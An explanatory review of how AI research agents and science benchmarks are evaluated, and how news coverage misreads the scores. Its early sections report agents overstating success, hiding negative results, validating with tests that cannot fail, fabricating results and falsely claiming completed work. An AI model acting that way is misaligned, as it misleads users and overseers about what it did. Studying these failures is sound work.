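A score alone doesn't show where a study went wrong. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks from published research, with the findings hidden from the agents. An agent acting as judge then searched the code, logs, data and report of all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure, and the most important kinds were also among the most common.

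| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in its work but kept the conclusion | 82.5% |
| Overstated success and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that its method didn't support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that its code didn't implement | 72.1% |
| Validated a result with a test that couldn't fail, or took a similar shortcut | 69.0% |
| Measured something easier than the task required | 68.1% |
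| Made claims that none of its runs supported | 60.5% |

The first row matches what GeneBench-Pro's designers saw on a smaller scale. Technical faults such as crashes made up only 7.9% of the failures the judge recorded. They seem to matter more in BixBench3, where agents have to process very large files with specialised software.

These percentages don't show how many runs were ruined, because the judge's labels don't record how serious a fault was. The judge had to discuss every stage of each study, and a program sent back reviews that weren't detailed enough. This encourages long lists of faults, and the judge recorded about 16 per run. Its labels are fairly accurate. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the experts hadn't given about 15% of the judge's labels, and the judge missed about 19% of theirs. Fei and colleagues don't compare the agents with human authors, who sometimes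 overstate their results too.

Some agents reached the right answer without doing the research. In one task, the agent was supposed to learn from examples how to solve a family of equations. The documentation happened to include one of the exact solutions, sin(π*x*), so the agent submitted that formula without opening the training data, and its error was close to zero.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined where in a study the quality drops. Nine systems had to redo a published project on decoding movement from brain recordings and establish ten specific claims, without access to the paper. They averaged 60.9 points out of 100 for design and planning but 42.2 for carrying out the experiments. When three of the systems began each stage with the paper's work from earlier stages instead of their own, their scores for the experiments rose by about 19 to 31 points. Weak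 plans and methods therefore caused much of the trouble in the experiments.

In the first round, the judge accepted 14 of the 90 claims (ten for each system). A second judge model accepted five, so the exact number is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that rubrics based on one paper may undervalue valid alternatives. On a second paper, systems established 25 of 88 claims. Repeated attempts changed the numbers but seldom turned a failed claim into a successful one.

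### Reports of work that never happened

Some reports describe work the agent didn't do, which a valid alternative analysis can't explain. In ResearchFlow-Eval's first round, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported success on eight claims, but the judge accepted only three of Sol's and four of Astra's. Into the Unknown provides more direct evidence. Of its 135 submissions, 90 had a paper that didn't match the code, 85 had a paper with numbers that contradicted the recorded results, and 68 had a paper that falsely claimed completed work.

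Some false claims come from faulty checks rather than deliberate invention. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments left out one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run. That program took its list of experiments from the same faulty script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found checks that were too lenient in 58 of them.

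Made-up results are rarer and depend more on the model. Fei and colleagues found them in three of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max. Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems, and they thought stronger models were unlikely to eliminate these claims.

The newest models make that prediction look too pessimistic. Into the Unknown found that Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have completed work in 11 of its 15 papers, while Opus 5.5 did so in two, GPT-5.6 Sol in four and GPT-6 Astra in one. Astra was also the judge and may have been lenient with its own papers, but this wouldn't explain the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

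An agent's closing message is a poor guide to whether it has finished. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 97 scientific tasks that specify the goal, the data and the required output. In one, the agent uses 18 microscope images to measure how quickly cells close a wound, then submits the code, tables, plots and a report. An agent passes a task only if everything it submits is correct. The best two models each passed 20 tasks (20.6%), although one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a mean score of 87.9 out of 100.

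Su and colleagues searched the final messages of 970 Claude Code runs for words that claimed completion. They found such words in 75.5% of the 849 failed runs and 90.1% of the 121 successful ones. About 750 runs therefore claimed completion, and about 109 of those, or 15%, had passed. The pass rate across all runs was 12%, so a claim of completion gave the user almost no information about whether a run had passed. "Lie" is too strong a word for many of the false claims, since some of those runs were missing only one small item.

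According to Fei and colleagues, the folder that the agent had created already contained evidence of most of the failures, so a person or another program could catch many of them by comparing the report with the code and logs. Outsiders often can't make that comparison. Of 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

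## Results in laboratories and in scientists' daily work

Even a test of a whole study starts with prepared files and ends with a grade. Working scientists also have to obtain their data and produce results that other people can build on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LifeSciBench doesn't measure research impact, and a high score on any benchmark doesn't show whether a model makes science faster or better. Evidence from research itself can help, but each kind is relevant to a different question.

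| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A solved open problem | A model can do this at least once | How often it fails, and what people contributed |
| A laboratory test of a model's design | The design works | Whether a scientist's design would have worked as well |
| A randomised trial of people with and without a model | Whether access to the model changes results | Whether a higher-scoring model would change them more |
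| Records of how scientists use a model | What work they give it | Whether the work was any good |
| Scientists' estimates of the time they save | How useful they find it | How much faster they really are |

### Open problems in mathematics and computer science

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until late in the work, when, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

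A month earlier, Anthropic had published a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

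Both problems were already famous, so neither result shows that a model can find a question worth asking. The Riemann proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can achieve together, and nobody knows how far Claude would have got without Alpöge's guidance. The 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence of autonomy because the model came up with the central idea, although "no human input" describes the core of the algorithm and not necessarily everything in the paper.

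Human help can also consist of encouragement to continue, which is easy to overlook. Before the full proof, Claude had found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, a non-mathematician on its staff, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself while he sent messages that were mostly variations on "keep going".

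A benchmark that allowed one attempt per task would have recorded a failure after those 650 ideas. Sumner contributed little or no mathematics, but he decided for the model whether to persist with a failing line of research, which is one of the harder judgments a scientist makes.

### Why autonomy is easier to establish for a proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No mathematician could read it all, but the Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, which is much less work than checking the proof. After that, the result no longer depends on anybody's scientific judgment. The remaining question about autonomy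 is who supplied the ideas, which can mostly be determined from the session records.

The result of a wet-lab experiment depends partly on the people who carry it out. Suppose a model proposes repeating the yeast test with the drug spread evenly over the plate. The technician who prepares the plate may correct a dose that makes no sense without mentioning it. The technician therefore deserves some of the credit if the experiment succeeds, and if it fails, the cause may be the design or careless handling of the plate. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a proof can be checked by formal rules, but to test a prediction about a protein, scientists have to make the protein and try it in a living system.

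A correct proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether his and Alpöge's extensive work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have contributed. OpenAI replied that an investigation had ruled out any contribution from their recent Codex activity, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this because the company holds the logs and the training data.

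Reported discoveries also lack a pass rate, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve. The 2026 results therefore show that models succeeded at least once in an unknown number of attempts. This is often enough in mathematics, where a program can check every attempt. A biologist who had to test 650 ideas at the bench to find a good one would probably run out of money before finding it.

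### Models and laboratory experiments

AI companies have also begun to apply their models to laboratory science. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes work on protein design and analytical chemistry as representative of some early parts of drug development. It adds that many aspects of speeding up the whole process have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability. A model could therefore become excellent at designing proteins without bringing a drug to patients much sooner.

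When a protein designed by a model works in the laboratory, that is good evidence for the design. To show that the model designs proteins better than a scientist does, the laboratory would also have to make and test human designs under the same conditions, preferably without knowing which designs came from the model.

Robots could take over some of the physical work, which would make the model's contribution easier to isolate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that real automation still covers a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments with animals are much harder to automate.

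### A randomised trial with beginners

The best evidence on whether a model helps with laboratory work comes from a trial that measured people's results instead of the model's answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks from a multi-step biology workflow. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 people had the internet without language models, and 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assessors didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

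The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Five people without models (6.6%) did so, compared with four people with models (5.2%). The differences on individual tasks weren't statistically significant either, though the model group did better on four of the five. It came closest to a clear advantage in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

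Because so few people finished, the main result is only weak evidence that the models didn't help. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the other group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the models could have reduced people's chances of finishing or more than doubled them. If the models truly doubled a completion rate of 6.6%, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

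Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, since anyone who drops out early misses all the later ones, but the pattern fits a modest benefit.

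The benchmarks had suggested much more than a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues had picked these models for their performance on biology benchmarks, and leading models had outscored experts on tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Some of the gap came from the models' mistakes. In one task they often recommended the wrong materials, so participants with models submitted their first requests sooner but requested the right materials no more often. The rest of the gap probably arose because some things are hard to teach through text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

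The trial tested beginners with models that are now well over a year old. Current models may help more, and an experienced biologist would catch more of the bad advice. The trial also measured assistance rather than autonomy, because the participants made every decision and did all the work by hand.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Beliefs about AI's usefulness can therefore differ greatly from its measured effect, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys.

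### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

Most evidence about established scientists comes from usage records. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than 580,000 research messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. On average, reading accounted for 28% of a scientist's research messages and writing for 27%. The scientists asked for clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests. Among requests for the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

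OpenAI was studying its own users. Shan and Chatterji work for the company, and Liao is a paid contractor there. The scientists had joined a programme offering free access to its models, so they were probably more enthusiastic about the models than their colleagues were. To protect privacy, a program classified the messages and no researcher read them, so nobody could check the classifications by hand, as critics point out in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

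The follow-up rate is not an error rate, because a scientist may ask for a revision after a good draft prompts a new idea, or may find a serious mistake and fix it without telling the model. The other two-thirds of requests include answers that scientists accepted, checked elsewhere or threw away.

The share of messages about a task is also a poor guide to how much of that work scientists delegate. A biologist may send six messages to get six rewrites of a paragraph, but only one to start an agent that analyses data all afternoon. Reading and writing can therefore dominate the messages even if agents do a large and growing amount of independent analysis.

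About 68% of the scientists used the tools to explore or refine research ideas, an early stage of research that benchmarks mostly leave out. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) breaks down the messages about research ideas in *科学家拿AI干什么？OpenAI新报告揭秘*. Scientists asked the model to propose research questions in 23% of them, to improve an existing idea in 36%, and to work on a specific problem they supplied in 35%. They still decide which suggestions to follow, and Liao told *Nature* that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers.

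### How much time models save

The same team surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that they completed research tasks about 1.9 times as fast with AI. Their estimates were 2.8 times as fast for writing research software and 1.35 times for administration. About 45% listed the time spent checking and correcting the output as a difficulty, making it the most common one. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimates, arguing that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

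In the survey, 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. They imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI and guessed how long it would take with it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) rightly calls the answer a forecast, and it doesn't show that AI has sped up discovery so far.

A second company's study had similar results. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined usage records from Google's Gemini with a survey of 637 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may also have attracted frequent AI users.

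Saving time at the computer speeds up only part of a research project. Suppose a ten-week yeast project takes four weeks of reading, planning and analysis and six weeks at the bench. If AI makes the computer work 1.9 times as fast, those four weeks shrink to about two, and the whole project takes about eight weeks. In the Google survey, 44% of scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A model that got better only at producing hypotheses would add to that backlog.

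### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. The company defines an intern as working under human direction, so its claim concerns an assistant.

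Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at public prices, and agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The second figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise describes it as a measure of how much work people hand over, not how many researchers agents could replace.

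The company also reports more experiments per researcher, but notes that its computing power grew too, which would allow more experiments even without better agents. Traffic in an internal channel for technical help has fallen, apparently because researchers now ask agents instead. This is a small but persuasive sign, since nobody was trying to reduce the traffic.

Success rates come closest to testing the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests, and found that success generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. The analysis covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, so, as with benchmarks, it probably overrepresents work that is easy to check. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to give their agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

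People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with the definition, since people direct an intern. However, the definition also covers some tasks of several days, and OpenAI reports that the need for steering increases with complexity. The definition doesn't state what success rate would have counted as missing the goal, so outsiders have no threshold for judging whether it was met.

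OpenAI's own data suggest that its agents have limited autonomy, since high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text they produce. The company calls its measurements preliminary and doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as they might suggest. The announcement is good evidence that agents do a great deal of useful work at one company whose research consists largely of code, but it would be weaker evidence about a biology laboratory even if every figure were exact.

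### Connecting scores to research

None of this evidence links a model's benchmark score to the research it later helps to produce. Among the records of use, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), an analysis of about 207,000 research sessions with Claude, comes closest. Scientists used AI most where the model already performed well, not on the problems they described as hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). This suggests that a model's ability influences how scientists use it, but use could also influence ability, because companies have an incentive to improve their models at what customers already do.

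The Scientific Discovery Evaluation, released in December 2025 by a team of more than 30 researchers, tests the same models on questions and on projects. It has 1,125 questions from 43 research scenarios and eight longer projects in which a model forms hypotheses, runs experiments and revises its ideas. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, models' performance on the questions did not always match their performance on the projects. GPT-5 and two other models answered questions about a family of metal compounds poorly, yet found the best compounds among millions of candidates. Models did well on questions about planning how to synthesise a molecule, but the routes they proposed in the project didn't work.

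The first result makes sense if a project lets the model try many options and see how each one does, which was also an advantage in TasteVal. In the second, one bad step can ruin an otherwise reasonable route. Eight projects with 2025 models can't establish how common either mismatch is, but they show that a score on related questions can mislead even within one narrow topic.

A study of whether benchmark scores predict progress in real research would have to assign models to scientists at random. If scientists choose for themselves, the most ambitious laboratories may pick the highest-scoring model and then publish more for unrelated reasons. Comparing successive models has a similar problem, because newer models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark, so any of those benchmarks would seem to predict progress.

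Comparing two models with different strengths would be more informative. Gemini 4 Argon is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on BixBench3, but Opus 5.5 passes more than three times as many runs on FrontierPhysics. If scientists did clearly better research with Opus 5.5, that would suggest FrontierPhysics is the better predictor of research results, at least for their kind of work. Establishing a general relationship between scores and research results would take many models. With only six, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant.

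The study would also need a sounder measure of research output than the number of papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in three large preprint collections that language models help scientists produce manuscripts faster, and that complex writing is becoming an unreliable sign of quality. Independent experts could judge the work without knowing which model had helped, and other laboratories could try to reproduce a sample of the results.

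A study comparing the output of scientists who use different models would need large groups because scientists differ so much in productivity. If the standard deviation of their output is half the average and a better model raises output by 10%, the study would need about 390 scientists in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

OpenAI may already have created the conditions for part of such a study. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that so many researchers applied for OpenAI's free programme that the company decided to allocate the first 10,000 places by lottery among eligible applicants. Comparing the later work of winners and losers would remove most of the bias from enthusiasm, because both groups wanted access. Some losers will have paid for a model or received a place in a later round, so the comparison would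 probably understate the benefit. It would also measure the value of access rather than the value of a higher benchmark score, unless OpenAI gave different models to different winners.

Time is the hardest requirement to meet because an experimental project can take years, while AI companies replace their models within months. The final results would therefore describe models that are no longer used. A study could measure an earlier outcome, such as the share of a model's recommended experiments that give a clear answer, but its designers would first have to show that this measure predicts better science.

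## How news reports misread benchmark results

Most people learn of a benchmark score from a headline, which has room for one number and few of the test conditions. Without those conditions, even a correct number can mislead. Some of the reports below make models look much better than they are, and others make them look worse.

### "Failed 63.9% of the Test"

In June 2026, the headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research* also included the words "Its Best Model Failed 63.9% of the Test". The figure is correct, since GPT-Rosalind's pass rate on LifeSciBench was 36.1%. The model still earned 57.6% of the points on average, according to Liu and colleagues, though readers used to school exams will probably assume it got 63.9% of the material wrong. The article also doesn't mention that an answer needs 70% of the points to pass, so readers can't know that an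 answer with 69% counts as a failure, the same as a blank one.

An accurate version would be "OpenAI's best life-science model earned 58% of the points on average and reached the 70% pass mark 36% of the time."

Some Slashdot readers saw the problem. One pointed out that a benchmark should have a low pass rate, because that leaves room to measure improvement, and that the same model could score 99.9% on an easier one. Another asked how a new biology graduate or a mid-career researcher would score, which nobody knows.

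The article also concludes that AI systems are "still far from autonomous scientists". LifeSciBench is poor evidence for this conclusion, which may well be true. Its tasks are single-turn, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can revise its plan after seeing a result.

### Two scores that changed places

HyperAI Super Neural's *GPT-5 Leads as OpenAI Unveils FrontierScience* gives GPT-5.2's scores as 25% on the Olympiad part and 77% on the Research part, the reverse of what OpenAI reported. The swap makes the model look three times as good at research problems as at exam questions. A careful reader could catch the mistake from the article itself, which later reports that more computing raises the Olympiad score to 77.1% and the Research score to 25%.

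News reports can misinterpret benchmark results even when their numbers are right. A caption in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* says that models "fail on three-quarters of research problems". The article mentions the ten-point rubric but not that an answer needs seven points to pass, so readers will assume that the failed answers were simply wrong, when even an answer that scored six out of ten counts as a failure.

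eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* (2025) manages to exaggerate in both directions. GPT-5.2 "crashed dramatically" on the research problems, yet the benchmark is also a sign of "a critical tipping point" at which AI becomes a genuine research collaborator. A 25% pass rate on 60 problems supports neither claim. The article also describes the problems as ones that typically occupy PhD researchers for weeks. The writers designed them to take at least three to five hours. The weeks seem to come from one expert, who recalled spending about three weeks on the mathematics of a similar problem.

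A reporter could have written, "GPT-5.2 answered 77% of competition-style science questions correctly, and a quarter of its answers to longer research problems earned at least seven points out of ten."

### "26–46% worse"

Smith writes in *LABBench2 Benchmark Shows AI Biology Agents Struggle with Real-World Tasks* that current models "perform 26-46% worse on realistic tasks versus simplified ones". Laurent and colleagues, who reported the original numbers, are partly responsible for the error because they wrote "-26% to -46%" where they almost certainly meant percentage points. Taken literally, "26% worse" understates the drop, because 26 points are more than 26% of any starting score below 100%.

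The phrase "on realistic tasks" misleads in the other direction. It implies that realism caused the whole drop, but some of the drop must come from the switch from multiple choice to open answers.

Gentic.news labels this article as AI-generated, and the text describes the full paper as missing from "the provided excerpt". In place of the missing details, the article describes an imagined task in which a model designs a PCR experiment, chooses controls, interprets an ambiguous gel and proposes the next step. None of the task types that Laurent and colleagues describe combines those steps. Of LABBench2's 1,912 tasks, 1,287 involve finding, reading or judging published documents such as papers, patents and trial records. Only 14 require a complete plan for a cloning experiment, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well models plan experiments.

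The accurate sentence is less dramatic: "Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on a new open-answer biology test than on its multiple-choice predecessor, depending on the model and the type of task."

### "Still can't do real scientific research"

In December 2025, The Decoder published an article on the Scientific Discovery Evaluation with the headline "New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research". *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports much more mixed results.

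Scientists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose research projects that interested them and divided each project into "scenarios", recurring pieces of reasoning such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. They then wrote questions for each scenario or generated them from existing datasets. The questions have multiple-choice or short answers that a program can check.

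Song and colleagues compared ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on the questions. The best average scores were 75% in materials science, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics, but scores varied widely between scenarios. GPT-5 scored 85% on working backwards from a molecule to its ingredients, but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a measurement of how its atoms respond to a magnetic field.

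GPT-5 had scored 86% on GPQA's hardest questions, and The Decoder presents its lower score on the new questions as a sign that exam results don't carry over to research. That could explain the gap, but so could the greater difficulty of the new questions. Song and colleagues deliberately included tasks that human experts could hardly do without software, such as inferring the electronic state of a metal atom from the structure of the surrounding compound.

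The researchers also collected the two questions in each scenario on which the leading models made the most mistakes. All the standard models scored below 12% on these 86 questions. That figure would have made an even gloomier headline, but the scores are low mainly because of how the researchers chose the questions.

For the eight projects, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning. In each project, the model proposes candidates, such as molecules or equations, and a program scores them. The model then proposes variations on the best candidates, and the cycle repeats.

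| Project | Result |
|---|---|
| Metal compounds that respond strongly to an electric field | Three models found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals |
| Equations that describe a changing system | Models were more accurate than PySR, a widely used program for this purpose |
| New crystal structures | The best models did better than many specialised generators |
| Protein design | Strong results |
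| Improving organic molecules | Strong results |
| Choosing genes to alter in an experiment | Strong results |
| Multi-step routes for making a molecule | Models did no better than traditional software |
| Lowest-energy arrangement of interacting magnetic spins | Only DeepSeek-R1 beat a simple evolutionary search |

Models therefore did well in six of the eight projects, which is hard to reconcile with the headline. "AI makes scientific discoveries" would also have been a bad headline, because the projects don't show that models can do research alone. People chose the goals, wrote the scoring programs and set the rules for keeping candidates, while the models supplied the ideas to try.

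Song and colleagues conclude that current models are far from a general scientific "superintelligence" but already show promise in many projects. Human scientists also do real research without being superintelligent. The Decoder's article includes both parts of the paper's conclusion, so a reader who read past the headline would have been reasonably well informed.

A fair summary would be that four 2025 models did well in six of eight computer-based search projects, but most couldn't beat older methods in the other two, and no model was best at everything.

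The article also reports that larger models and longer reasoning were reaching their limits in scientific discovery. GPT-5 was only slightly better than its predecessor o3, and raising its reasoning effort from medium to high barely changed its biology score but raised its chemistry score from 53% to 60%. These results were weak evidence for a general limit, and later results are evidence against one. GPT-5 scored below 5% when OpenAI began building GeneBench, and by June 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol reached 28.7% on the harder GeneBench-Pro.

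### The Erdős problems

The best-known overstatement came from AI researchers themselves. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

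The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's website means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. The Decoder misquotes this as "misinterpretation", which is a milder criticism.

*OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), a Bloomberg column, then overcorrected by saying that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and presented them as its own. By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references, and people at OpenAI, not the model, described them as new solutions. Finding the papers was also useful, because mathematicians often use different terms for the same idea, which makes old results hard to find. Even the person who maintained the list had overlooked these. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, saw such literature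 searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

What happened fits in one sentence: "GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that a specialist website still listed as open."

AI soon did more than look up existing mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved what mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years about the best possible solution to a problem. This time OpenAI published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026).

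The October claim would have been easy to check by asking Bloom what "open" meant or by reading the papers that GPT-5 had found.

### How quickly a score ages

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 19% by the end of the year. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems.

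During this period, in June 2026, Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections raised scores but left the models' ranking broadly similar, according to Backlist's summary of the audit, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

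These corrections explain very little of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. Even if no model could have solved any of the 19 faulty problems, a score of 5% on all 50 problems would be only about 8% on the 31 sound ones. Some of the progress also came from a higher token limit, which Epoch raised tenfold per problem from November 2025 because models were increasingly running out.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen almost as fast. The index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A news report from October 2025 that AI could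 do 2.5% of freelance work was accurate at the time, but about a year later its figure was too low by a factor of 16.

Better models account for only part of this increase. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents stronger scaffolds, with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work before submission.

A change of grader could also look like progress. The Center for AI Safety tuned a judge model to match human grades on earlier agents, then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. Switching from human graders to this judge would have multiplied the newer models' scores by two to three, even if the models hadn't changed. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so its scores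 were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much work they could do.

Some scores change much more slowly. On BixBench3, GPT-6 Astra is only about a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who finds a year-old score should look for a newer result before repeating it, rather than assume that models have since solved the benchmark.

### Developers who test their own models

OpenAI wrote LifeSciBench, GeneBench-Pro and FrontierScience, and its own models led all three at release. This can happen without cheating, because a company trains its models to do what it considers important and is likely to test for the same things. The connection is explicit in LifeSciBench, which OpenAI designed to measure and improve GPT-Rosalind, the model that scored highest on it.

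Liu and colleagues don't name the model that grades LifeSciBench. In *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), Joy Jiao of OpenAI says that it is GPT-5.5, using rubrics that outside experts wrote. GPT-5.5 therefore graded its own answers as well as its competitors'. Its pass rate was only 2.1 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a slight bias toward its own style could explain the difference. GPT-Rosalind's 12.5-point lead over Gemini is harder to explain this way. The ranking also left out Anthropic's models, so "leads the benchmark" meant that GPT-Rosalind beat four other models, two of them OpenAI's own.

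A developer's involvement in a benchmark can also disadvantage its own models. When creating FrontierScience, OpenAI discarded some tasks that its internal models got right, so it expects the test to be somewhat biased against those models.

FrontierMath shows how an outside organisation can check whether a developer has an unfair advantage. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them held out. That is 25% of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 11% of those it could. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it had, we would expect the model to do better on those. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, but the result makes a large one unlikely.

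Outside testing can produce a considerably different score from the one in the headline. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. Buntz reported in September 2026 that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models. Both figures can be correct. The higher one measures what the model can do with software adapted to it, while the lower one is the better basis for comparing it with rivals.

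OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model. On Artificial Analysis's main index (2026), Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost. For a laboratory choosing between the two, the lower cost is probably the more useful news.

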